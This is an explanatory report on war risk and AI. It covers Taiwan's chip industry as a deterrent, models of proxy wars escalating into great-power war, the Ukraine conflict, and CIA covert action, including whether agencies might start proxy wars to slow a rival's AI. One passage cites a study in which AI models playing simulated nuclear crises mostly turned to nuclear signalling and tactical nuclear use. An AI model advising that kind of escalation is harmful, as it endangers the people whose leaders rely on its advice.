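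A war would cost China a great deal, but part of the loss would come from disrupted trade and a financial panic, which would probably follow even if Taiwan made no chips. Chips also cannot explain most of the peace so far, because China did not invade in the almost four decades between 1949 and the founding of TSMC in 1987, when the sea and the American navy protected the island. American intelligence agencies do not list chips among the factors they expect Beijing to weigh.

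Chips could still matter by making the United States more willing to intervene. In Fearon's auction, the side that cares more can bid higher, and China has long cared more about Taiwan than the United States has. American dependence on TSMC narrows that gap. This may be the strongest version of the silicon shield argument, but the effect weakens as chipmaking moves to Arizona. A future president with a full supply of American-made AI processors would have less reason to risk a nuclear war for the island. Taiwan slows this shift with an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology at home first.

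Critics of export controls worry that they make Taiwan's chip industry a target instead of a deterrent. In the example, a declining state is more likely to fight if it would lose little in a war and if its rival is pulling ahead quickly. Controls on AI chips make both conditions more likely, because they reduce what Chinese AI laboratories would lose if TSMC stopped working and leave most of TSMC's AI processors to the Americans. Taiwan's factories are also a much easier target for China than hundreds of data centres in the United States.

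This argument has two weaknesses. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and China's economy as a whole is still more exposed than America's to a loss of foreign chips. So much of the deterrent remains, whatever happens to Chinese AI laboratories.

Destroying Taiwan's fabs would also do little to help a Chinese government that feared American AI. It would stop new deliveries, but the United States would keep its lead in installed chips. If an American laboratory were close to superintelligence, the attack would come too late to stop it. If American progress were slower, the attack would probably delay it by a few years at most, and Powell's theory suggests that states can usually manage a slow decline by bargaining. In either case, China would have made the United States an open enemy with strong reason to mobilise.

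Chips make that bargaining harder in another way. Fearon notes that compromise is difficult when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell finds that such a concession leads to war only if it changes the balance of power by a large jump. Chinese control of Taiwan might cause such a jump, because the United States would lose its main supplier of AI processors even if China could not run the fabs. An American government that might once have accepted some form of unification would now have to consider the effect on its AI industry.

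Selling China more chips would be a modern version of the compensation Fearon describes, in which a rising state shares its strength to avoid being attacked. The sales would give Beijing more to lose from a war and slow the growth of the American lead, but they would also give China more computing power for its army and for any AI race it chose to run. Large sales make sense if the main danger is that China becomes desperate, but are a mistake if it is that China becomes confident. On present evidence, Beijing is neither visibly racing nor planning an invasion for 2027, so neither danger is pressing enough to justify a large increase or cut in chip sales.

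AI weapons could also affect the risk of war over Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders on balance, because attackers have to move in the open, and troops crossing about 100 miles of sea would be especially exposed. If Taiwan adopted cheap AI-guided drones on the scale that Ukraine has, Chinese commanders might conclude that an invasion would only get harder, which would be a motive for preventive war unrelated to superintelligence.

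The motive would affect when China chose to attack. To stop American AI, it would have to act before the Arizona plants could make and package processors in large numbers, around 2029. If it simply wanted Taiwan, it would do better to wait until Americans no longer needed the island's chips, unless it feared the island's new drones more than the American navy.

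## How a proxy war could grow into a great-power war

Great powers could also end up at war without any of their governments choosing it, if they backed opposite sides in a smaller war. A war between them could affect AI development even if it began far from Taiwan. Fighting between Russia and NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, would put ASML's Dutch factories at risk from Russian missiles. A clash between the United States and China over a reef in the South China Sea would endanger the ships that carry fuel to Taiwan.

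### Two models of escalation

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers on AI and war have concentrated on conflict between great powers and neglected the smaller wars that could lead to it. These include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They also argue, more tentatively, that such wars make loss of control over AI more likely. Their first model follows individual wars as they grow:

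great-power wars a year = smaller wars a year × share with great powers on opposite sides × chance of escalation × chance that de-escalation fails

Escalation here means that the outside powers confront each other directly, perhaps because their forces meet by accident or because an ally pulls them in. De-escalation means any effort to stop the confrontation from becoming a war, such as talks or quiet concessions. The model separates the two because leaders can manage even a very dangerous crisis well, as they did over Cuba in 1962.

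Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers into their model, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose 60 smaller wars are under way each year, close to the 61 conflicts researchers counted in 2024, and great powers back opposite sides in a tenth of them, making six proxy wars. If each proxy war has a 5 per cent chance a year of bringing the great powers into confrontation, there will be an average of 0.3 confrontations a year, or about one every three years. If de-escalation fails in 5 per cent of confrontations, there will be an average of 0.015 great-power wars a year, or about one every 67 years.

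If de-escalation failed 15 per cent of the time instead, the rate would triple to 0.045 a year, or about one war every 22 years. Because de-escalation has to work almost every time, a modest fall in its success rate can raise the risk of great-power war as much as tripling the number of proxy wars.

Real values are hard to find. Kempkey and colleagues cite research on how often allies join each other's wars, which bears on the second factor. Allies join between 23 and 30 per cent of the time if researchers count every treaty, but about 75 per cent of the time if they count only the situations that a treaty specifically covers.

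In the second model, smaller wars can worsen relations between great powers in general. The model multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis leads to war and by an instability factor. The factor is 1 if smaller wars make no difference and higher if they worsen relations. Suppose, again for illustration, that great powers have a crisis every two years and that 2 per cent of crises end in war, which gives 0.01 great-power wars a year. An instability factor of 1.5 would raise the rate to 0.015, and smaller wars would be responsible for the extra 0.005.

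A proxy war could grow into a great-power war by pushing a country to change protectors. In 2023 Azerbaijan launched a military operation against Armenian-held territory while Russia, Armenia's protector, was busy in Ukraine. Armenia has since turned towards the West. A new protector's promises are untested, so rivals may be tempted to test them. Great powers also learn from smaller wars which new weapons work, and each then hurries to match the others.

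The second model is harder to check than the first because nobody can observe how many crises there would have been without the smaller wars. Adding the two models' results would count some risks twice, since a proxy war that escalates is itself a great-power crisis.

### Why no Cold War proxy war became a superpower war

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars but never went to war with each other. This record is the strongest objection to the first model, since it suggests that the chance of escalation to direct war is close to zero.

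Forty years without a great-power war is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of war were 1.5 per cent a year, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of getting through forty years without one. The annual chance would have to exceed 7 per cent before so long a peace became less than 5 per cent likely. The 73 years since the Korean War are more informative. At a constant 4.5 per cent a year, there would have been only a 3 per cent chance of avoiding a great-power war since then, so if the risk is that high now, it must have risen.

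Kempkey and colleagues reply that the Cold War was very dangerous and that de-escalation repeatedly succeeded, sometimes narrowly. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. During the Cuban missile crisis, a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base left a single crew physically able to launch nuclear missiles without authority. They also cite the political scientist Paul Huth, who found that in 58 cases where a great power committed to defending an ally, the commitment failed to deter the adversary 41.4 per cent of the time.

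Less of this evidence bears on proxy wars than Kempkey and colleagues suggest. The false alarms came from missile-warning systems, and most would have happened without a proxy war. Huth's cases go back to the nineteenth century, so in many of them neither side had nuclear weapons.

The Korean War is better evidence. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Soviet backing, and the United States sent troops. When those troops advanced towards the Chinese border, China intervened, and Chinese and American soldiers fought each other until the armistice of July 1953. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American aircraft. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as a close call because it did not become a war between the superpowers. But if China was already a great power in 1950, which is debatable because it was poor and had no nuclear weapons, then one proxy war did become a great-power war.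 That would still fit the invented rate of 0.015 a year, which gives a 33 per cent chance of exactly one such war in forty years.

Both superpowers limited the fighting in Korea. President Harry Truman rejected General Douglas MacArthur's proposals to attack China itself and dismissed him in April 1951. American officials knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in the war but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have led to demands for retaliation.

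The crisis of October 1973 went through the same stages in less than three weeks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers flew weapons to opposite sides. After a ceasefire broke down and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, hinted that he might send troops. The United States raised its forces' alert level to DEFCON 3. Within about a day Moscow dropped the idea. Washington pressed Israel to halt, and the United Nations sent peacekeepers from countries other than the two superpowers.

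In 1973, leaders had hours to decide and could message each other directly. Each superpower could also restrain its ally without giving up its own aims. Kempkey and colleagues think that conditions like these and a shared understanding of what might lead to nuclear war explain the Cold War record. They doubt that all of these conditions would hold in a war fought with AI.

Proxies can also help great powers avoid fighting each other. From 2014 to 2022 Russia fought in eastern Ukraine largely through local forces, which let it pursue its aims without clashing directly with the West. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the danger between Russia and NATO rose when Russia abandoned this approach and invaded openly. The factors in the first model may therefore partly offset each other, because a great power that becomes more involved in a war may also work harder to hide its role, which makes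 confrontation less likely.

### What has kept the war in Ukraine from spreading

Since 2022 Russia has been fighting Ukraine, which NATO members supply with weapons, so there are nuclear powers on both sides. President Joe Biden wanted to help Ukraine defend itself while avoiding a war between NATO and Russia. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes his government's policy as "learning by doing" under great uncertainty. Western governments gradually sent stronger weapons, including rocket artillery in 2022, tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 Biden let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Vladimir Putin responded by loosening Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons and firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro, but he did not attack NATO.

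People disagree about whether this caution was wise. Heinrichs, in *Relearning Escalation Dynamics*, argues that Russian threats succeeded in deterring NATO from giving Ukraine enough weapons, and that American restraint emboldens adversaries. The opposing view is that Russia would have reacted more violently if the weapons had arrived all at once. The outcome fits either view, because we can't observe how Russia would have reacted to faster deliveries.

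In the RAND report *Escalation in the War in Ukraine*, Frederick, Cozad and Stark (2023) identified three likely reasons for Russian restraint. Moscow feared NATO's response, worried about other countries' reactions, especially China's, and believed it could achieve its goals without going further. They still judged Russian nuclear escalation highly plausible.

Moscow's belief that it can win without escalating now looks the least secure of the three. *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that in December 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe called the war virtually a strategic stalemate, but that he thinks Putin receives a much rosier picture. A leader who believes he is winning has little reason to escalate. Ratcliffe expects Putin to consider diplomacy if Ukraine survives the winter, but by the RAND report's reasoning, he might also consider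 stronger weapons.

Russia's demands go well beyond Ukraine. According to UNN's *Putin issued the US an ultimatum regarding Ukraine* (2026), which cites the New York Times, a Russian document dated 10 November called for an end to all Western military supplies to Ukraine, a return to the limits on NATO's deployments that Moscow first demanded in 2021, and restrictions on British and French nuclear weapons. The Times's sources suggest that this may be an opening position.

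North Korea is the only foreign state to have sent an army into the fighting. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that more than 16,000 North Korean troops have gone to Russia and at least 2,000 have died, according to AzerNEWS's *South Korea estimates 2,000 North Korean soldiers killed in Ukraine war*. Most have served in Russia's own Kursk region, which probably made a Western military response less likely than if they had fought in Ukraine. But Ukrainian intelligence says a North Korean missile unit in Russia's Voronezh region has been attacking Ukraine since the summer. It also says North Korea suspended missile and shell deliveries this autumn after a quarrel with Russia, according to UA.News' *Military aid to Russia from North Korea has been halted* (2026). A former Ukrainian official disputes this account of the deliveries but no longer expects large reinforcements this winter,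 according to KBS World's *La Corée du Nord ne devrait pas envoyer de renforts militaires*.

Western governments have kept their armies out of the fighting, though European troops have been training in Poland for a possible mission to Ukraine after the war. On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, one about 35 kilometres from the exercise. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said this was probably an intentional provocation (ABC News, *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also thinks Russia did it deliberately, to test NATO's response (NV, *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks*, 2026). Some Polish politicians now want to shoot down missiles still over Ukraine. NATO acts only when all its members agree, and its secretary general, Mark Rutte, says there is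 no consensus on this.

Poland has had at least eight missile and drone incidents since 2022, according to UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026). In the deadliest, in November 2022, an explosion killed two Poles in the village of Przewodów. Investigators concluded that it resulted from Ukraine's attempt to stop a Russian attack. If NATO had retaliated that night, it would have attacked Russia for an explosion that Ukrainian air defences caused. On 20 November a Swedish fighter pilot had permission to shoot down a Russian missile but held fire because bad weather prevented a visual check of the target, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026).

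When jamming sends drones off course, it is harder to establish whether they hit their intended targets. In early December a drone strike on Kyiv damaged the German embassy. Germany's foreign minister accused Russia of knowingly accepting the risk of such damage, while the Russian ambassador suggested that Ukrainian air defence could have caused it. Proto Thema's *Ένταση Ρωσίας-ΝΑΤΟ για τα drones στην Ουκρανία*, citing CNN, notes that Ukrainian jamming makes it unclear whether the embassy was the original target.

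The fighting has also spread geographically. In November Ukraine sank a Russian warship in the Libyan port of Benghazi. The same month, Moscow told Estonia that Estonia's actions were bringing it to the brink of open war. Estonia had accused Russian security services of trying to burn down a defence company and announced that it would close its border crossings with Russia, according to Slovenske novice's *Moskva grozi članici Nata z odprto vojno*. On 2 December the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the threat of the war spreading had grown alarmingly, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *Rubio warns of growing threat of Ukraine war spilling over* (2026).

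A ceasefire would lower these risks without removing them. Charap and Priebe (2024) question the common assumption that Russia would attack a NATO member if it did well in Ukraine. They think a war between Russia and NATO may be more likely to come from a second full-scale invasion of Ukraine that escalates, or from a crisis in which each side feels pressure to strike first.

### How AI could change each factor

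Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make great powers more likely to back opposite sides in a war, and to make proxy wars more likely to escalate. They are a little less sure that AI will weaken de-escalation. They predict only the direction of each change, and they think the total effect of proxy wars on the risk of great-power war may be small. They also assume that capable AI will spread to smaller states and armed groups.

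AI could make smaller wars more frequent, because cheap autonomous weapons give rebels and weak states abilities that only major powers once had. But the same weapons increase an invader's losses, and a government that has watched Russian armour fail against Ukrainian drones may decide not to attack its neighbour.

AI also makes it easier for outside powers to get involved. Ejazi and Ahmadyan (2025) argue in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Military Strategy* that states can use AI to compete through proxies without losing human lives. Sending software and drones is easier to deny than sending advisers. This secrecy might tempt more governments to take part, but it could also help them avoid a confrontation, as it did when Soviet pilots flew in the Korean War.

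An autonomous drone that picks its own point of impact, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could cause a confrontation by mistakenly hitting an embassy or an allied aircraft. Unmanned weapons can also make escalation less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

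De-escalation depends on time and reliable information, and AI could reduce both. If armies let machines choose targets and respond within seconds, diplomats have little chance to intervene. Forged videos could make a government believe in an attack that never happened, or doubt a real apology. But AI could also help investigators quickly find out where a missile came from, and new technical standards for recording the origin of images could make forgeries easier to detect.

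Leaders may also ask AI models for advice in a crisis, and the evidence on the likely results is mixed. In a 2026 King's College London study of 21 simulated nuclear crises, 95 per cent involved nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use, according to Vision of Humanity. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models to assess the real war in Iran as it unfolded, and found that they did not default to predicting catastrophe, though their assessments included the risk that a stray missile could accidentally draw in an alliance. Models may be more cautious when assessing a war than when playing a side in a simulated one.

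The table puts some of these possibilities into the first model, with 60 smaller wars a year throughout.

| Invented case | Great powers on opposite sides | Escalation | De-escalation fails | Great-power wars a year | Chance of none in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.015 | 55% |
| AI makes all three slightly worse | 12% | 6% | 7% | 0.030 | 29% |
| AI also improves crisis management | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0.017 | 50% |
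| De-escalation alone gets much worse | 10% | 5% | 15% | 0.045 | 16% |

If AI makes proxy wars slightly more common and slightly more dangerous, and crisis management slightly worse, the risk that one of these wars grows into a great-power war doubles. But better crisis management can offset most of the added risk, even if proxy wars become more common and more dangerous.

AI's effect through the second model is less certain. Kempkey and colleagues are almost sure that wars such as Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely. That depends partly on whether new weapons keep favouring defenders, as cheap drones arguably have in Ukraine.

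## Whether intelligence agencies start proxy wars

People often accuse intelligence agencies of starting proxy wars, in which great powers back opposite sides. The accusation can mean several things. An agency starts a war if it sets people fighting who would otherwise have stayed at peace. It arms a side if it sends weapons, money or advisers into a war that others had already begun. It exploits a war if it uses the fighting for another purpose, such as wearing down a rival's army. All three are forms of covert action, which means operations meant to change events abroad while hiding the sponsor's role.

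### Five documented cases

In Guatemala in 1954, the CIA started the fighting. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to remove the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whom his government thought too close to the communists. The CIA recruited an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, trained and armed about 480 men in neighbouring countries, and sent them over the border on 18 June. Its pilots bombed towns while its radio station falsely reported that a much larger rebel army was advancing. Guatemala's officers feared an American invasion and would not fight, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June. The Soviet Union took almost no part, so the conflict was hardly a proxy war between great powers. A civil war began six years later and killed around 200,000 people.

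Angola already had three armed movements when the CIA got involved. They had all fought Portuguese rule, and as Portugal prepared to leave in 1975 they fought each other for control. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one movement, and the CIA sent money and weapons to the other two. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2025), a study of American archives, reports that CIA director William Colby told President Gerald Ford in June 1975 that the Soviets would match American aid and there would be "no happy ending". Congress banned the aid within a year, but the war lasted until 2002.

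The war in Afghanistan comes closest to one that an agency started to tie down a rival. Communists seized power in Kabul in April 1978, and by the next spring much of the country was in revolt. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, recalled in his memoirs that a Pentagon official asked at a meeting in March 1979 whether keeping the revolt going might draw the Soviet Union into a quagmire like Vietnam. In July President Jimmy Carter approved a little over $500,000 in non-lethal aid to the rebels. Soviet troops invaded in December. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later suggested that the aid had made the invasion more likely.

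The evidence for Brzezinski's later account is thin. The sum was tiny, and Soviet records show that Moscow mainly feared its Afghan allies would lose the war or turn to the West. Nedal and Schramm also describe an April 1979 meeting where officials worried that Moscow might learn of an American role, and Brzezinski said this risk implied "we should not undertake covert activity at all". After the invasion, the United States exploited the war on a huge scale. The CIA armed the rebels through Pakistan, and American support continued after the last Soviet troops left in 1989 because Washington hoped the rebels would overthrow the Soviet-backed government.

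The CIA's role in Nicaragua falls between starting a war and arming one side. After left-wing Sandinista rebels took power in 1979, small groups of the old regime's soldiers, trained by Argentina, raided the country from Honduras. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan approved CIA support for these fighters, known as the Contras, and they grew into an army of more than 10,000. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by training and arming the Contras, but could not establish that it had created them. Without American money, the raids would probably not have grown into a war that lasted most of the decade.

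Russia did most to start the war in the Donbas in 2014. Local people had protested against the new government in Kyiv, and some seized public buildings. But the fighting began in earnest in April, when Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, led armed men into the town of Sloviansk. He later told a Russian newspaper that he had pulled the trigger of the war and that the protests would have fizzled out without his unit. Girkin had reason to exaggerate his part, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had controlled the separatist areas since May 2014. Russian regular troops joined the fighting in August 2014.

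| War | Fighting before the outside power acted | Main role of the outside power |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1954 | None | The United States started it |
| Angola, 1975 | Three rival armed movements | The United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba armed sides |
| Afghanistan, from 1979 | Widespread revolt | The United States armed a side, then exploited the Soviet invasion |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Small border raids | The United States turned raids into a war |
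| Donbas, 2014 | Protests and occupied buildings | Russia started it, then sent troops |

Intelligence agencies can start wars, but they have needed willing local fighters and, in the wars that lasted, a conflict that already divided the country.

### How often covert action worked

The fullest count of American operations is in the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018), which lists 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. The list includes coups, assassination plots and secret help for election candidates, so only some of the attempts involved arming rebels. O'Rourke told the Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs podcast that 25 of the 64 covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power and the rest failed.

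O'Rourke relied on records that become public after about 25 years, and thinks she missed some cases. She is most likely to have missed operations that worked and stayed secret. But even if she missed ten of those, the success rate would rise only to 47 per cent. She also found that most operations "failed to remain covert" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2019).

Replacing a government also did little for American security. In a discussion of the book, *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Ryan Grauer notes that the new governments were no less likely than others to have military disputes with the United States over the next ten years, and that governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to have them. Countries where Washington had tried to change the government were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards, perhaps partly because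 Washington chose countries that were already unstable.

The attempts were most likely to succeed against weak countries that were both democracies and American allies, and had poor prospects against strong, hostile states. One of O'Rourke's cases is Ukraine, where the CIA supported partisans against Soviet rule in the early Cold War. The partisans were already fighting when the help arrived, and Soviet forces crushed them.

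### Who authorises covert action

A U.S. Senate investigation in 1976 found that senior officials outside the CIA, such as George Marshall, the secretary of state, and George Kennan, his head of policy planning, first proposed that the agency run covert operations. The National Security Council, where the president meets his main advisers on defence and foreign policy, authorised secret propaganda in December 1947 and soon added political and paramilitary operations.

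For the next quarter-century Congress asked few questions. For example, the CIA ran 33 covert projects in Chile between 1963 and 1974 with the approval of the White House's review committee, but briefed Congress on only eight. In 1970 President Richard Nixon told the CIA, without a review by the full committee, to stop Salvador Allende from taking office as Chile's president.

In 1974, the Hughes-Ryan amendment barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress. This decision is called a finding. Under later laws, the president must put it in writing and normally inform the two intelligence committees before the operation starts, though in exceptional cases he can inform only eight senior members of Congress. These rules do not cover ordinary military operations,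 even secret ones.

The Senate's Church Committee was also meant to determine whether the agencies were, in its words, "out of control". Its chairman, Frank Church, had asked whether the CIA was a rogue elephant, and the committee concluded that, broadly, it was not. Most of the operations that later caused scandals had begun with a president's wishes.

Intelligence agencies can create pressure for more covert operations. The CIA's first covert action office judged its staff by the number and importance of the projects they started. It grew from 302 employees in 1949 to 2,812 in 1952, not counting more than 3,000 contract staff overseas. The Korean War caused much of that growth, but vague instructions from the State and Defense departments also gave officers great freedom to propose work. An agency like this can exaggerate a threat or the chances of success without disobeying the president.

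Nedal and Schramm argue that attention from Congress restrains presidents more than formal rules do. They measured attention by counting how often members spoke about intelligence in floor debates, and found fewer regime-change operations when members spoke about it more. Publicity threatens a secret operation even when it comes from supporters. When Congress banned aid to the Contras in the 1980s, the president's own staff evaded the ban by raising money abroad and diverting profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

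In October 2025, officials said President Trump had secretly used these powers to authorise CIA action in Venezuela, according to *Poison Cigars, Propaganda and Coups Litter C.I.A. History in Latin America* (Yuhas, 2025). Russia's intelligence agencies answer to Vladimir Putin, and no parliamentary committee there has comparable power to ask about their work.

### The CIA in Ukraine since 2014

The CIA's present partnership with Ukraine began on the night of 24 February 2014, just after President Viktor Yanukovych fled to Russia. The new head of Ukraine's security service, Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, found his headquarters dark and files burning. He called in the local heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and asked them to help rebuild the Ukrainian service. This account comes from The Boston Globe's *The spy war* (2024), a New York Times investigation based on more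 than 200 interviews.

The Americans were wary because an earlier partnership had collapsed when Ukraine swung back towards Moscow. They wanted proof that the Ukrainians could supply useful secrets. In 2015 the head of military intelligence, Valeriy Kondratiuk, gave them a stack of files on Russia's northern fleet, including submarine designs. From about 2016 the CIA trained a commando unit that captured Russian drones and communications gear for American technicians to study. It also supported a network of spy bases that includes 12 secret sites along the Russian border.

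The Ukrainians did not always do what the Americans wanted. After 2016 they began assassinations and other lethal operations, which the White House thought they had agreed not to carry out. Washington threatened to end its support but never did, because the intelligence from Ukraine was too valuable. When Russia invaded in 2022, CIA officers in western Ukraine warned the Ukrainians where Russia planned to strike.

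Trump temporarily cut off intelligence and weapons to Ukraine in early 2025 after a quarrel with President Zelensky. CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned him that the agency's officers in Ukraine would be in danger, and Trump let the CIA keep sharing information about Russian threats there. From June 2025 the CIA helped Ukraine choose weak points in Russian oil refineries to hit with drones. According to Il Giornale's *Abbiamo trovato qualcosa che funziona*, which summarises another New York Times investigation, Trump praised the strikes because he could deny any part in them.

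In August 2026, Military Times' *‘Everybody loves a winner’* reported that intelligence sharing was back at full strength. By October Trump was threatening to end it unless Ukraine stopped attacking refineries. People who have worked with Ratcliffe think he would obey an order to stop sharing without trying to change the president's mind, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine continues to receive intelligence from CIA*. The CIA can evidently lobby for its work in Ukraine, but it has not continued that work against the president's orders.

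### Whether spies caused the war in Ukraine

Some people say that Western agencies caused the war by organising the uprising that overthrew Yanukovych. The best evidence that Americans interfered is a phone call, leaked in early February 2014, in which the diplomat Victoria Nuland and the US ambassador discussed which opposition leaders should join a new government. The call shows that US officials had favourites, but not that Americans organised the protests, which had begun in November 2013 when Yanukovych dropped an agreement with the European Union.

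Critics also point to foreign money. According to Freedom Bunker's *Aaron Maté* (2026), the journalist Aaron Maté notes that the financier George Soros's foundations had spent $181 million in Ukraine by 2015. Maté wonders whether Western intelligence was linked to some of it, but he offers no evidence and says we may never know. The money went to almost 17,000 projects over more than two decades, an average of about $10,600 each.

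A second claim is that the CIA's presence provoked the full-scale invasion of 2022. This claim is better supported, because the bases existed and Russia knew that Western spies were at work. A senior European official told The New York Times that late in 2021 the head of a Russian spy service had told Putin that the CIA and MI6 were controlling Ukraine and preparing to use it against Moscow. Putin may have believed this, or it may have suited a decision he had already made.

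The newspaper found that Ukrainian officials courted the CIA, while Americans hesitated for fear of provoking the Kremlin. Most of the people interviewed had an interest in saying so, but their account fits other evidence. The partnership became close only after Russia had taken Crimea and sent agents into the Donbas. Washington also publicised the Russian build-up before the 2022 invasion to try to prevent it, which would have been odd if it had wanted Russia to attack.

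Western help made Ukraine harder to control, which would have given Putin a reason to act before it grew stronger, but Russia made the decision to invade in both 2014 and 2022. Washington exploited the war once it was under way. In April 2022 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said he wanted to see Russia weakened to the point that it could not repeat such an invasion.

### A proxy war to slow a rival's AI

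There is no documented case of an intelligence agency starting a proxy war because of AI, and no declassified record, court case or well-sourced leak shows that an agency has even proposed one. Such evidence might take years to appear. The CIA's bases in Ukraine stayed largely out of the news for most of a decade, and governments have treated AI as a race for only a few years.

The idea that intelligence agencies start proxy wars has come up mainly in speculation about the Iran war. One commenter on an online AI forum suggested that the West might have wanted to create new problems for China before 2027. The commenter also worried that China might use American distraction in the Gulf to take Taiwan and overtake the United States in AI, but presented both ideas as guesses.

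Others have published similar arguments. The American Spectator's *Broadly Speaking, the Iran War Is About China* says that about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports go to China. In Middle East Eye's *Why the war on Iran matters for the global AI energy race*, the economist Mohammad Reza Farzanegan suggests that the war may partly reflect a struggle over energy for data centres, since a friendlier Iran could mean cheaper fuel. He quotes the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, who said an American partnership over Iranian and Venezuelan oil would be "China's nightmare". In *The War Behind the War*, the blogger Singh also sees AI's need for electricity as a motive behind the official reasons.

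None of these writers shows that AI influenced the decision to attack. Graham was talking about oil, and Farzanegan himself points out that the war raised energy prices instead of lowering them. Iran supplies only about 11 per cent of China's imported crude, according to Spiked's *No, America's war with Iran is not about China* (2026), and China generates hardly any of its electricity from oil. Al-Rashed writes in *The Iran war and the alleged plot against China* that Washington relaxed its restrictions during the war to let China buy Iranian and Russian oil. The war was also not a proxy war on the American side, because American forces did much of the fighting.

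Intelligence agencies recently tried to start a proxy war inside Iran. In March, CNN reported that the CIA was working to arm Kurdish groups so that they could "tie down" Iranian forces while civilians rose up, according to Ynet's *The CIA's plan to spark an uprising in Iran*. *Mossad armed Kurdish militias with Hamas, Hezbollah weapons before Trump halted plan* (Eichner, 2026) reports that Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, also armed Kurdish militias, and that Trump reportedly cancelled the plan under Turkish pressure. Trump later said that the United States had sent weapons but the Kurds had kept them, according to Hannity's *Trump Says U.S. Armed Kurds In Failed Attempt To Undermine Iran Regime*. The aim was to weaken Iran's government, and nobody involved has mentioned AI. But the episode is a recent example of how such plans go, since the press learned of it early, a third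 country objected, and the proxies, by Trump's account, kept the weapons.

The American government has a motive to slow Chinese AI. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, many officials came to believe that whoever built human-level AI first might gain a lasting advantage, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They chose to restrict China's access to chips. China's motive to slow American AI is less clear than Russia's, because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, as IAPS notes.

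Tying down a rival's army is a poor way to slow its AI laboratories, because armies and laboratories need different resources. The United States fought Iran directly in 2026, and its technology companies still raised their spending on data centres. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack chips and capital. A border war would use little of either at first, and it might even lead Beijing to put more money into military AI.

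Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best example of a war that set back a country's AI. Sanctions cut Russia's access to advanced chips, and its digital ministry said about 100,000 IT workers had left within the year. A foreign agency that wanted to repeat this would have to get a rival country to launch an invasion that outraged chip-producing countries enough to impose sanctions.

The CIA has also found it hard to start wars against China. During the Korean War, the State Department and the military asked for paramilitary operations in Korea and China. The U.S. Senate investigation found that the CIA bought about $152 million worth of foreign weapons in that period for guerrilla forces that never existed. From the late 1950s, the CIA trained and armed Tibetans who were already in revolt against Chinese rule. The Tibetans gathered some useful intelligence but never threatened China's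 hold on Tibet, and the CIA ended its support around the time Nixon opened relations with Beijing.

Even a successful covert war might not slow the rival's AI. If such a war had a 39 per cent chance of success, as in O'Rourke's data, and success had, say, a one-in-four chance of slowing the rival's AI at all, the plan would work about one time in ten. The war could also damage the sponsor's own AI industry. The Iran war endangered Gulf data centres and, more seriously, Gulf investment in AI, according to Epoch AI. A war near China could spread to Taiwan.

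An intelligence agency that started a proxy war would have to keep its role secret, because a rival government that found out would have good reason to retaliate. Yet large covert operations usually become public. AI-guided drones might hide who was behind the fighting for a while, but a proxy that suddenly had advanced drones would attract attention.

A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI development would have easier ways to do it than having its intelligence agency start a proxy war. Export controls are public and legal, and they directly limit the rival's access to computing power. They have forced Chinese laboratories to train models on weaker chips, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank. The US government has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which makes it unlikely that it is planning a secret war to slow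 Chinese AI.

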